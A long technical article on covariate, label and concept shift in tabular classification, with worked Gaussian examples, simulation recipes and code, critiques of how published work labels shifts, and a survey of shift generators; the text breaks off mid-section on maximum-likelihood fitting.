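# Covariate, label and concept shift in tabular classification: how each affects the decision boundary and why models fail differently

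## What a classifier learns from a table and the three ways the data can change

A tabular classifier is a program that predicts a category from the columns of a table. Each row describes one case, such as a loan applicant or a patient. Most columns hold measurements, called features, and one holds the class to predict, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". Developers fit the classifier to rows whose class they know and then apply it to rows whose class they don't. The standard theory assumes that both sets of rows come from the same source in the same proportions. This assumption often fails, for example when a bank enters a new market or a hospital sees different patients in January than in August. Researchers call the mismatch distribution shift, or dataset shift, and it can make a classifier that did well in testing do badly in use.

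When the data change, how badly a classifier fails depends on what changed and on the model. The usual taxonomy separates changes in the inputs (covariate shift), in the class frequencies (label shift) and in the rule that links inputs to classes (concept shift).

### The joint distribution and the optimal boundary

Each row has features $x$ and a class $y$. A joint distribution $p(x,y)$ describes how probable each combination of features and class is. The training distribution produced the training rows, and the test distribution produces the rows the classifier is used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between the two distributions.

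A joint distribution factorises in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Factoring the joint distribution as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ means drawing a case's features first and then its class given those features. Factoring it as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$ means drawing the class first and then features typical of that class. The term $p(x)$ describes where the rows lie, $p(y\mid x)$ is the labelling rule (usually a noisy one), $p(y)$ gives the class frequencies, and $p(x\mid y)$ describes what members of each class look like.

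The best decision at a given point depends only on $p(y\mid x)$. With two classes, the rule with the fewest errors predicts class 1 wherever $p(y=1\mid x)$ exceeds one half, so the optimal boundary is the set of points where the two classes are equally probable. Even this rule makes mistakes, because the features rarely determine the class completely.

A small example makes all of this computable. Give the table two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Class 0 follows the normal distribution $N((-1,0), I)$, a round cloud centred on the point (−1, 0) with variance 1 in every direction. Class 1 follows $N((1,0), I)$, and each class supplies half the rows. The density of each cloud falls off as the exponential of minus half the squared distance from its centre, so the log-odds of class 1 (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of class 0) come to

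$$\log\frac{p(y=1\mid x)}{p(y=0\mid x)} = \tfrac12\left[(x_1+1)^2-(x_1-1)^2\right] = 2x_1$$

The second feature cancels out, so the optimal boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$. A row at $x_1 = 0.5$ belongs to class 1 with probability 73%, and a row at $x_1 = 2$ with probability 98%. Each centre lies one standard deviation from the line, so the optimal rule misclassifies 15.9% of the rows, the lowest error rate possible on this distribution.

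### What changes and what stays fixed

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose a lender fits a model to predict loan default using customers who came into its branches, then opens a website that attracts younger applicants with shorter credit histories. If an applicant with a given income, debt and history is as likely to default as before, only the mix of applicants has changed, so the optimal boundary stays where it was.

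Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Diagnosis is the standard example. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, then used during a January outbreak. The disease produces the same symptoms as before, but more people have it. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough. The probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia is then 0.8% at the old prevalence and 30% once 5% of patients have the disease.

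Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. In a recession, for example, applicants with the same income and debts default more often than before. The labels in the old rows reflect the old default rates, so a classifier can't learn the new relationship from those rows, however many there are.

### Why the categories overlap

These definitions use different factorisations, so they don't exclude one another. If class 1 rises from half of the rows to 80% in the base example and both clouds stay in place, that is label shift by definition. But $p(x)$ also changes, because more rows now lie on the right, and so does $p(y\mid x)$. A row on the line $x_1 = 0$ used to belong to class 1 with probability 50%, and that probability is now 80%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 rise by the same factor of 4 at every point, which moves the boundary left. This label shift therefore also meets the definition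 of concept shift, though it is a very simple one that a single number describes.

Label shift has two limiting cases. If the features carry no information about the class, a change in class frequency changes only $p(y\mid x)$. If the features completely determine the class, every probability is already 0 or 1, so multiplying the odds changes nothing and the label shift is also a covariate shift. Most tables lie between these extremes.

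Covariate shift usually changes the class frequencies. If the log-odds of the base example stay at $2x_1$ but the test rows, with both classes pooled, follow $N((1,0), I)$, class 1 makes up 78% of the rows instead of 50%. Someone who only counted classes might well report label shift. But the class 0 rows now centre on $x_1 = 0$ instead of −1, so $p(x\mid y)$ has changed, and a correction designed for label shift would move the decision boundary, which should not change.

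This problem arises because applied work commonly counts any change in $p(y)$ as label shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, classify the HELOC table of home-equity loans as label shift because its class frequencies differ substantially between the two sets of test rows. They don't examine whether $p(x\mid y)$ stayed fixed, and their results give a reason to doubt it. They score models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of the positive class above a random member of the other. This depends only on the distribution of scores within each class, so a strict label shift can't change it for a fixed model. The drop they report on HELOC must therefore come from features that changed within the classes or from sampling noise, which is possible because the in-distribution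 test used only 278 rows.

Covariate shift assumes that the labelling rule $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, but the training distribution defines that rule only on its support, the region where it has data. If the bank's new applicants include people unlike anyone in the old table, the assumption has no definite meaning for them. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift, an average difference between the old and new rules, can take arbitrary values once the supports differ. They propose instead to pair each training point with nearby test points and compare the labels across pairs. The base example avoids the problem because normal distributions have some density everywhere, although a finite sample will contain very few rows far from the centres.

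### The competing names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers were using different terms for the same idea and sometimes meant different things by the same term. The terminology hasn't become much more consistent since.

| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | X shift, population drift |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | prior probability shift, target shift, shifting priors |
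| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | often $p(x)$, by convention | conditional shift, Y\|X-shift, real concept drift |

"Concept drift" is the least consistently used of these terms. Some authors use it only for concept shift, others for any change in the data over time. Researchers who work on data streams often distinguish "real" drift, which changes $p(y\mid x)$, from "virtual" drift, which changes only $p(x)$.

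"Conditional shift" can mean two different things, so a reader has to check the formula to know which one applies. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as a synonym for concept shift, a change in $p(y\mid x)$. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tables, uses it for a change in $p(x\mid y)$ while the class proportions stay fixed.

Lipton and colleagues give "sample selection bias" as another name for covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rightly reject this usage, because biased selection is a cause of shift, and the type of shift depends on what drove the selection. If inclusion in the training table depended only on the features, it can cause covariate shift, and if it depended only on the class, it can cause label shift.

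Their paper contains slips that matter because people still cite it for the definitions. Its formal definition of prior probability shift keeps $p(x\mid y)$ fixed, but its concluding summary keeps $p(y\mid x)$ fixed, which is the condition for covariate shift. It also presents, as a covariate shift, a one-feature example in which the optimal boundary moves. The two classes start centred on −1.5 and 1.5, and the second centre then moves to 0.5. If each point still has the label of the cluster it came from, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.5, but only because $p(y\mid x)$ has changed. A true covariate shift doesn't change the optimal boundary wherever both distributions have data.

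Definitions of concept shift still differ on whether the other factor must stay fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require it to, and they put simultaneous changes in $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ in a separate category, which they considered "impossible to solve" at the time. The broader definition counts these mixed cases as concept shift combined with covariate shift.

### Which way the causes run

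A table of training rows doesn't show which factor will stay fixed later, but knowing how the data arise can make one assumption more plausible than another. In a 2009 chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey tied covariate shift to data that arise as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, with the features first, and prior probability shift to data that arise as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, with the class first. Moreno-Torres and colleagues built this distinction into their definitions, under which covariate shift exists only where the features cause the class, and prior probability shift only where the class causes the features.

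*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains why the direction of causation is linked to the type of shift. The argument assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in those frequencies is no reason to expect the mechanism to change. When a model predicts an effect from its cause (causal prediction), the features are the cause and the mechanism is $p(y\mid x)$. A change in the inputs should leave $p(y\mid x)$ the same, and this is covariate shift. The paper's example is predicting how cells splice genes from the DNA sequence, which differs between species while the splicing machinery stays much the same. When a model predicts a cause from its effects (anticausal prediction), the mechanism is $p(x\mid y)$, and a change in how often the causes occur produces label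 shift. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because the intention to write a 7 produces the image.

Under this assumption, $p(x)$ contains no information about $p(y\mid x)$, so extra unlabeled rows shouldn't help a causal prediction, though they may help an anticausal one. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this in results from three earlier studies, and the later *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as a nontrivial prediction of the theory. These results are evidence for the independence of cause and mechanism, but they don't show that the mechanism stays the same in any particular bank or hospital.

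The causal direction can also be hard to decide. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify card fraud as a problem where features cause the class, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. But one could also say that the theft of a card causes the odd purchases. Many tables contain both causes and effects of the class. A patient's record may include smoking, a cause of lung disease, and cough, an effect of it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies such tables and points out that the covariate shift assumption contains implicit causal claims. If the disease becomes more common only because more people smoke, $p(y\mid x)$ can stay fixed even with cough among the features. If a new pathogen raises the risk for both smokers and non-smokers, the chance of disease given smoking changes, and generally so does the share of smokers among the sick, so neither covariate shift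 nor label shift describes the whole table.

### The models

Linear models, mainly logistic regression, set the log-odds equal to a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so their boundary is a straight line. They fit the base example exactly, with weights 2 and 0. If the true log-odds are not a linear function of the features, no choice of weights reproduces them, and statisticians call the model misspecified.

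Boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tree splits the data on one feature at a time and predicts a constant within each resulting box, so the decision boundary is stepped and the prediction stays constant beyond the range of the training data. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual implementations.

Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, which lets them form smooth, curved boundaries. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, found that neural networks had caught up with boosted trees when given a larger time budget and used in an ensemble of several configurations.

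Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, work differently. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, describe the method. Developers train one network on millions of synthetic tables. A user then gives it a labelled training table together with new rows, and the network returns predictions in a single pass without any refitting. It approximates

$$p(y\mid x, D) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

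where $D$ is the labelled table and $\theta$ stands for a process that might have generated it. The prediction is an average over such processes, with more weight on those that fit $D$. During pretraining, the labelled rows and the new rows always come from the same process. The assumption of no shift is therefore part of what the network learned.

These models now lead on tables without shift. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that they overtook boosted trees on small and medium benchmarks in the preceding year, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the TabPFN-3.5 model ranks first of 89 entries on TabArena. BeyondArena is a benchmark that includes test rows from later dates or from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital. Tuned and ensembled neural networks still score highest on its grouped, temporal and large tables, though TabPFN-3.5 matches them on grouped and temporal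 tables of up to 100,000 rows.

### Two ways to score a failure

The shift gap is a model's accuracy, or another named score, on held-out rows from the training distribution minus the same score on rows from the test distribution. Loza and colleagues report ROC-AUC gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 for the foundation models they tested. Relative regret is the model's test error divided by the lowest achievable test error, minus one. It is 0 when the model's error matches that minimum and 1 when it is twice the minimum.

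The shift gap can be positive even when the relative regret is 0. Suppose the log-odds stay at $2x_1$, as in the base example, but the test rows follow $N((0,0), I)$, so more of them lie near the boundary. The rule $x_1 = 0$ now misclassifies 22.2% of rows instead of 15.9%, a shift gap of 6.3 percentage points. Its relative regret is 0 because the rule is still optimal and the errors increased only because the rows are harder to classify.

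If class 1 instead rises to 80% of the rows and both clouds stay in place, the same rule still misclassifies 15.9% of each class, so its overall error stays at 15.9% and the shift gap is zero. But the best rule for the new class frequencies has an error of only 11.2%, so the relative regret is 0.42. Monitoring accuracy alone would miss this failure. In the previous case, it would have suggested that the model was at fault, although no model could have classified those rows better.

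Computing relative regret requires knowing the best achievable error. For data generated from known distributions, this error can be calculated from their formulas. For a real table, the usual substitute is the lowest error that any model reaches after training on plenty of rows from the test distribution. This substitute can be lower than the true optimum only by chance in a finite test set, so the estimate of regret tends to be too low.

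## Building two-feature test data for each shift

A simulation provides the best achievable error. It also establishes which kind of shift has occurred, as long as it changes only the intended factor. It is easy to change another factor by accident, usually by changing rows' feature values but keeping their old labels.

### The procedure

1. Choose a base distribution with a known formula for $p(y\mid x)$.
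2. Name the factor to hold fixed: $p(y\mid x)$ for covariate shift, $p(x\mid y)$ for label shift, and $p(x)$ for a pure concept shift.
3. Change the other factor in the same factorisation.
4. Redraw everything that depends on the changed factor. If the features change, this includes the labels.
5. Compute the new optimal boundary from the new $p(y\mid x)$.
6. Draw a large sample and check that the factor from step 2 has stayed the same.

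The base example, with its two round clouds and log-odds of $2x_1$, satisfies step 1. A noisy version of "two moons", a toy dataset in which each class lies along one of two interlocking half-circles, also satisfies it. The noise is needed because $p(y\mid x)$ is otherwise undefined away from the arcs. With normal noise, $p(x\mid y)$ is an average of small round normal densities centred along that class's arc, which a program can compute at any point. The optimal boundary for balanced classes is the curve where the two averages are equal.

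Step 6 needs far more rows than an ordinary test. An error rate near 16% measured on 1,000 rows has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, large enough to hide some of the differences below. With a million rows, the standard error is under 0.04 points, and two-feature rows take very little compute to generate.

### A recipe for each shift

In the pseudocode, `sigmoid(z)` stands for $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns log-odds into a probability.

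For covariate shift, draw the features from a new distribution and the labels from the old rule:

```
x  <- draw n rows from N((1, 0), I)       # new p(x)
p1 <- sigmoid(2 * x1)                     # old p(y=1|x)
y  <- 1 with probability p1, otherwise 0
```

The optimal boundary stays at $x_1=0$. You can check that $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged by comparing the share of class 1 in narrow bins of $x_1$ between the training and test samples. Around $x_1=0.5$, it should be 73% in both. The overall share of class 1 will differ, as expected.

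For label shift, the order reverses:

```
y <- 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0  # new p(y)
x <- draw from N((2*y - 1, 0), I)         # old p(x|y)
```

The log-odds become $2x_1+\log 4$, so the boundary moves to $x_1=-0.69$. To check this shift, we compare the features within each class. Class 1 should still centre on (1, 0) and class 0 on (−1, 0), both with variance 1 in each direction.

For a pure concept shift, draw the features exactly as in training, throw away the class that helped to generate them, and label the rows by a new rule:

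```
c  <- 0 or 1 with equal probability
x  <- draw from N((2*c - 1, 0), I)        # old p(x)
discard c
p1 <- sigmoid(2 * (x1 - 1))               # new p(y=1|x)
y  <- 1 with probability p1, otherwise 0
```

The boundary moves to $x_1=1$. The check ignores the labels and compares the features alone, which should be indistinguishable from the training features.

A rule can also change in only one part of the plane, and whether a test detects the change then depends on where the test rows lie. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) illustrates this with a linear classifier on two features. After the rule changes, the old model misclassifies rows in one region. Retraining gains little if the rows to be predicted lie far from that region, but it may gain a lot if they lie close to it. A test of concept shift should therefore record where its test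 rows lie as well as how the rule changed.

### The translation mistake

The most common way to simulate covariate shift is to add a constant to a feature in the test rows and keep the labels. This looks right because only the features change.

Adding 1 to $x_1$ in every test row of the base example moves the centre of class 0 to (0, 0) and the centre of class 1 to (2, 0). The optimal boundary moves to $x_1=1$, halfway between them. The old boundary, $x_1=0$, now passes through the centre of class 0, so the old rule misclassifies half of that class. It also misclassifies 2.3% of class 1, for an overall error of 26.1%. The probability that a row at $x_1=0$ belongs to class 1 falls from 50% to 12%. Because the labelling rule has changed, this is concept shift, together with a change in $p(x)$.

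The covariate shift version keeps the same moved features but redraws each label from the old rule. The boundary stays at $x_1=0$, and the old rule errs on 14.1% of the rows, down from 15.9% in training, because more rows now lie far from the boundary.

A few lines of Python produce both numbers. They leave out $x_2$, which affects neither the labels nor the rule:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
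n = 1_000_000
y = rng.integers(0, 2, n)
x1 = rng.normal(2*y - 1, 1) + 1                  # move rows, keep labels
y_new = rng.random(n) < 1/(1 + np.exp(-2*x1))    # redraw from the old rule
old_rule = x1 > 0
print(np.mean(old_rule != y), np.mean(old_rule != y_new))
```

The output should be within 0.001 or so of 0.261 and 0.141. Adding the concept shift from the previous recipe gives every combination of old and moved features with the old and moved rule:

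| Features | Labelling rule | Share of class 1 | Optimal boundary | Error of old rule | Best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 50% | $x_1=0$ | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| moved by +1 | old (covariate shift) | 72% | $x_1=0$ | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| old | moved by +1 (concept shift) | 28% | $x_1=1$ | 24.6% | 14.1% |
| moved by +1 | moved by +1 (rows translated with labels) | 50% | $x_1=1$ | 26.1% | 15.9% |

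Almost all the added error in the last row comes from the change in the labeling rule. Moving the features alone slightly lowers the error of a classifier that was optimal in training, but someone who called this row covariate shift would conclude that covariate shift adds ten points of error.

The same reasoning covers any reversible transformation $T$ of the features. If the labels travel with the rows, the new rule at a point $x$ is the old rule at the point the row came from:

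$$p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{train}}(y\mid T^{-1}(x))$$

This equals the old rule only if $T$ moves each row to a point with the same class probabilities. In the base example, the log-odds don't depend on $x_2$, so translating rows along $x_2$ while keeping their labels produces a true covariate shift. Translating them along $x_1$ never does.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this mistake in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer when unsure. To test them under shift, they train on two moons and transform the test rows in three ways: a shear that adds 1.25 times the second feature to the first, a rotation by 30 degrees, and a translation by (1.0, −0.5). The labels stay with the rows, but their appendix calls the results "controlled covariate shifts".

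All three transformations would move the optimal boundary of the base example. The old rule would misclassify 26.6% of rows after the shear, 19.3% after the rotation and 26.1% after the translation, while the lowest achievable error would stay at 15.9% after all three. In the two moons dataset, using its usual coordinates, the translated upper moon crosses the lower moon's former position near (0.13, 0) and (1.87, 0), so rows at those points now have the opposite class.

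Rabanser and Papernot found that abstaining no longer isolated the easy rows under these shifts, and they attribute this to covariate shift. Their two-moons result is better read as showing that confidence scores become misleading when the labelling rule changes, because the moved rows keep their labels and, with only two features, easily land where the other class used to be. Keeping the label is easier to defend for the corrupted photographs they also tested, because a blurred cat is still a cat and few clean pictures of other things look like it.

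Translating rows with their labels can still be the right simulation. If a laboratory buys a machine that reads one unit higher, each patient's reading changes but the diagnosis stays the same. Translating the rows by one unit tests how well a classifier performs on readings from the new machine, and this change is a concept shift.

### Setting the strength

A test usually needs several strengths of shift, and a comparison between kinds of shift needs a common scale. *TAFFY* provides one. Its developers use it to vary the synthetic tables on which they pretrain a model, but the method suits tests equally well. It starts from a large pool of rows drawn from the base distribution and gives row $i$ a weight

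$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\tau\,s(x_i,y_i))}{\sum_k \exp(\tau\,s(x_k,y_k))}$$

The score $s$ determines the kind of shift, and $\tau$ determines its strength. For label shift, each class gets a random score. For covariate shift, the score is the negative distance from a randomly placed centre, so rows near the centre become more common regardless of class. A third option changes $p(x\mid y)$ but keeps the class frequencies fixed. It uses a different centre for each class and normalises the weights within each class, because normalising over the whole pool would generally change $p(y)$ too.

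The measure of strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over test rows of the logarithm of the test density divided by the training density. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. On a pool of $n$ rows it equals $\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)$, and it never falls as $\tau$ rises, so a program can find the right $\tau$ by repeated halving of an interval:

```
pool <- n rows from the base distribution
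find tau such that sum(w * log(n * w)) = 0.1
test <- draw rows from pool with replacement, using probabilities w
```

*TAFFY* sets the target at 0.1 for all three shifts and describes it as mild. For balanced classes, it gives a split of about 72 to 28:

$$0.72\log\frac{0.72}{0.5}+0.28\log\frac{0.28}{0.5}\approx 0.10$$

Shifts with equal divergence can still differ in difficulty. In the base example, a label shift of this size moves the optimal boundary by 0.47 and gives the old rule a relative regret of 0.18. A pure concept shift that slides the rule along $x_1$ can move the boundary by about 0.68 for the same divergence. A covariate shift of any strength leaves the boundary in place. Translating rows with their labels by a distance $d$ gives a divergence of $d^2/2$, so the translation by +1 above has a divergence of 0.5, five times the *TAFFY* target. A test report should therefore state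 the relative regret of the old optimal rule beside the divergence.

Reweighting also loses information, because a few heavily weighted rows carry less than many equally weighted ones. The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. By this measure, the 72 to 28 split keeps 84% of the pool, and stronger shifts keep much less. The divergence also cannot exceed $\log n$ for any $\tau$, and it reaches that limit only when all the weight falls on a single row. Drawing fresh rows avoids both problems when the formula for the base distribution is available.

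### Ready-made generators

Several libraries produce shifted data with one call. Their labels for the shifts vary, so the useful comparison is what each option holds fixed.

| Generator and option | What it does | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| skada, covariate shift | selects rows by their features | $p(y\mid x)$, if no noise follows |
| skada, target shift | samples each class at a new rate | $p(x\mid y)$ |
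| skada, conditional shift | rescales and translates rows with their labels | $p(y)$ |
| biquality-learn, covariate shift | selects rows along one direction | $p(y\mid x)$ |
| biquality-learn, prior shift | thins out one class | $p(x\mid y)$ |
| biquality-learn, concept drift | corrupts labels at rates that depend on the row | $p(x)$ |
| STAGGER, SEA, rotating hyperplane | replace the labelling rule | $p(x)$ |
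| CaDrift, covariate shift | changes the variables that have no causes | $p(y\mid x)$, if the table hides nothing relevant |
| CaDrift, distributional shift | changes causal mechanisms | depends on which mechanism |

skada is a Python library for domain adaptation, the practice of fitting a model to one distribution for use on another. Its function `make_shifted_datasets` creates one class as a filled ellipse and the other as four small clusters. For covariate shift, Gnassounou, Flamary and colleagues, in *Source code for skada.datasets._samples_generator*, generate a pool 100 times as large as they need and select rows with a probability that falls with distance from the point (0, 2). The selection ignores the labels, so it does what redrawing them would do. For target shift, the default takes 90% of the rows from one class instead of 50%.

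Noise weakens the covariate-shift guarantee because the function adds it after selecting the rows. skada's *Plot dataset source domain and shifted target domain* uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise moves each row, so a row observed at one point may have started slightly to the left or right, and the proportion from each side depends on $p(x)$. When selection changes $p(x)$, it also slightly changes the class probabilities at the observed point. A strict test should leave the noise off or select the rows after adding it. Target shift doesn't have this problem as long as the noise is the same in both samples.

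The conditional-shift option multiplies every feature by 0.7, adds 1 and keeps the labels. This is the transformation discussed earlier, and the name is suitable, though an older skada page calls it concept drift. The subspace option flips the sign of both features. That changes the rule in the plane, but the sum $x_1+x_2$ still separates the classes in the same way, so this option is useful for testing methods that look for a stable combination of features. The library also has a simpler function, `make_shifted_blobs`, which makes test rows by copying the training rows and moving them by a constant. Because these rows aren't a fresh sample, a model that memorised the training table could look better or worse than it should.

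biquality-learn, a library for learning from two datasets of unequal quality, changes existing tables. biquality-learn's *Effect of Synthetic Corruptions on Toy Dataset* applies four changes to 500 rows of noisy two moons, and none of them moves a row. For covariate shift, biquality-learn's *bqlearn.corruptions.make_sampling_biais* selects rows along the first principal component, the direction in which the features vary most. If the class doesn't depend on that direction, the resulting test may be very easy. For what the library calls class-conditional shift, biquality-learn's *bqlearn.corruptions.make_cluster_imbalance* divides each class into clusters and makes some of them rarer. This changes $p(x\mid y)$ and generally the rule too, and it keeps the class frequencies only if both classes lose the same share of rows.

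The older generators come from research on data streams, where rows arrive one after another and the rule changes over time. STAGGER, from 1986, describes objects by size, colour and shape and switches between logical rules such as "small and red". It has only 27 possible objects, so its "boundary" is a lookup table. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) describes the numerical generators. SEA has three features, one of them irrelevant, and assigns the class by comparing the sum of the other two with a threshold, which changes when drift occurs. If both features are uniform between 0 and 10 and the threshold rises from 8 to 9, 8.5% of the rows change class, and the share below the threshold goes from 32% to 40.5%. Judged by class counts alone, this would again look like label shift. The hyperplane generator uses ten features and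 a flat boundary with random weights. One version rotates the boundary gradually, while Komorniczak restarts the generator with a new random seed, which replaces the boundary at once.

You can draw the optimal boundary for SEA data if you drop the irrelevant feature, or for hyperplane data if you use only two features. Neither dataset offers covariate shift or resembles real streams in how rows relate over time. In *CaDrift*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) found no sign that successive rows were correlated in SEA, whereas every column was correlated over time in two real streams of electricity and weather data.

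CaDrift, a generator by Barboza and colleagues, makes each row depend on earlier ones. It builds a causal graph in which each variable is a function of its causes plus noise that carries over from one row to the next. To create covariate shift, it changes the distributions of the root variables, which have no causes in the graph, and keeps every function the same. To create what Barboza and colleagues call distributional shift, it changes the functions. It can make either change suddenly, in small steps, or by mixing old and new rows for a while.

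Whether these options produce the intended shift depends on which variables the table includes. If it includes every variable in the graph, changing a root variable leaves $p(y\mid x)$ fixed, even when some features are effects of the class. But some of the CaDrift test streams keep only a random subset of the variables from graphs of 100 to 200. If a hidden root variable raises the chance of class 1, making its high values more common raises that chance for rows with the same visible features, and the intended covariate shift becomes a concept shift. An intended concept shift can also turn out to be a covariate shift, because changing a function that links two visible causes of the class alters $p(x)$ but leaves the labelling rule alone. Changing the function that produces the class ensures a concept shift.

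Barboza and colleagues introduced a covariate shift at the 500th row of two small streams and saw no visible drop in accuracy, whereas changes to the functions usually caused one. This fits the intended distinction, but their models kept learning from new labels throughout, which a classifier fitted once can't do.

### Shifts made from real tables

Toy distributions leave out most of the difficulties of real tables, such as dozens of related columns, missing values and rare categories. The simplest way to keep these is to resample real rows with a bias, which means assigning weights to rows the model has not trained on and drawing the test set according to those weights. For covariate shift the weights must depend only on the features, and for label shift only on the class. The *TAFFY* scores work here without modification because they don't use the formula for the base distribution.

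"Only on the features" must mean only on the features the model receives. gael-varoquaux.info's *Covariate shift* simulates a shift in the PhysioNet sepsis data, starting from a study population with a broad range of admission delays. Selecting patients by delay is a covariate shift for a model that has delay as a column. If the model lacks that column and late admissions carry extra risk, the selection will change the chance of sepsis among patients with identical visible features. This is the same hidden-variable problem as in CaDrift, but real tables don't come with the full causal graph needed to check for it.

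Resampling can't create rows that the table doesn't have. Raising the average age of a test set means drawing the few oldest people repeatedly, so the accuracy estimate depends on a handful of cases. Resampling also can't produce an arbitrary new labelling rule. Sampling weights that depend on both features and class change the rule, but only where the pool contains both classes. For any other change to the rule, the experimenter has to rewrite labels, and the test data are then only as realistic as the invented rule.

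van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, replace resampling with a generative model, a network that learns to produce new rows resembling the real ones. Their method, 3S Testing, works as follows:

1. Train the generative model on the real test rows.
2. Choose one or more columns and give them a new distribution, for example a higher average age.
3. Draw values for those columns from the new distribution.
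4. Have the model generate the rest of each row, including the class, given those values.
5. Score the classifier on the generated rows, and repeat for other strengths.

Step 4 of the toy-data procedure is the redrawing step. The method assumes that the distribution of the other columns, given the chosen ones, stays the same. This gives label shift if the chosen column is the class, and covariate shift if the chosen columns are features, since $p(y\mid x)$ then stays fixed. Van Breugel and colleagues leave concept shift out of scope.

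They compared the method with rejection sampling, a form of biased resampling, and with shifting the mean of the real rows. They measured the reference accuracy on a much larger set of real rows. On the Adult census table, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 2.6 points with generated rows, 5.9 with the shifted mean and 15.9 with rejection sampling. Rejection sampling did badly on all five tables, with average errors from 15.9 to 25.1 points. The test put it at a disadvantage because the shifts covered the whole range of each feature, and the most extreme ones left few real rows to draw from. For mild shifts in a large table, resampling should be much closer, and it has the advantage of using only real rows. Shifting the mean adds a constant to one column and leaves the rest of the row alone, which is the translation mistake. It also produces implausible people, such as a sixty-year-old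 with the work history of a thirty-year-old.

The method can also use partial knowledge of a real target population. van Breugel and colleagues trained models on American cancer patients and estimated their performance on British patients, using the British distributions of some features. Across seven kinds of model, the average error of the estimate was 0.023, compared with 0.180 for rejection sampling and 0.258 for the unmodified American test rows. Rejection sampling gave a more accurate estimate for one of the seven. The comparison covers only one pair of countries, so it is weak evidence on how well simulated shifts predict real failures in general.

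A generative model adds no information about regions where the real table is empty. It fills them by extrapolation, so the class it generates for a ninety-year-old may reflect patterns among people of seventy. It may also blur the labelling rule everywhere, which would lower a classifier's score even without any shift. van Breugel and colleagues suggest training several generators and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, though computation rises in proportion to the number of generators and they used a single one for most of their experiments. Generators of the same type can share an error, so agreement between them is only limited evidence that they are right. Another control, which takes little computation, is to generate rows with no shift and score the classifier on them. If its accuracy differs from its accuracy on the real held-out rows, the difference comes from the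 generator, and a gap of similar size on the shifted data is very weak evidence of an effect of shift.

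## Covariate shift: why a model can fail when the correct boundary has not moved

Covariate shift leaves the optimal boundary in place wherever both distributions have data, because that boundary depends only on $p(y\mid x)$. A classifier that has found the optimal boundary has nothing to relearn. Classifiers still often lose accuracy under covariate shift, and the right response depends on why they lose it.

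### When the model can represent the true rule

Suppose that for some parameters $\theta^*$ the model's probabilities equal the true $p(y\mid x)$ everywhere. Developers usually fit a classifier by minimising the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument that covariate shift leaves the best parameters unchanged. At any single point $x$, the expected log-loss of other parameters $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by a KL divergence, which can't be negative:

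$$\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\left[\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\right]=\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\ge 0$$

Since $\theta^*$ is at least as good as any alternative at every point, it is also best on average, whichever points are common.

That argument assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that ordinary fitting by log-loss is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. The excess loss on test rows, meaning the part above the lowest achievable loss, is proportional to

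$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}$$

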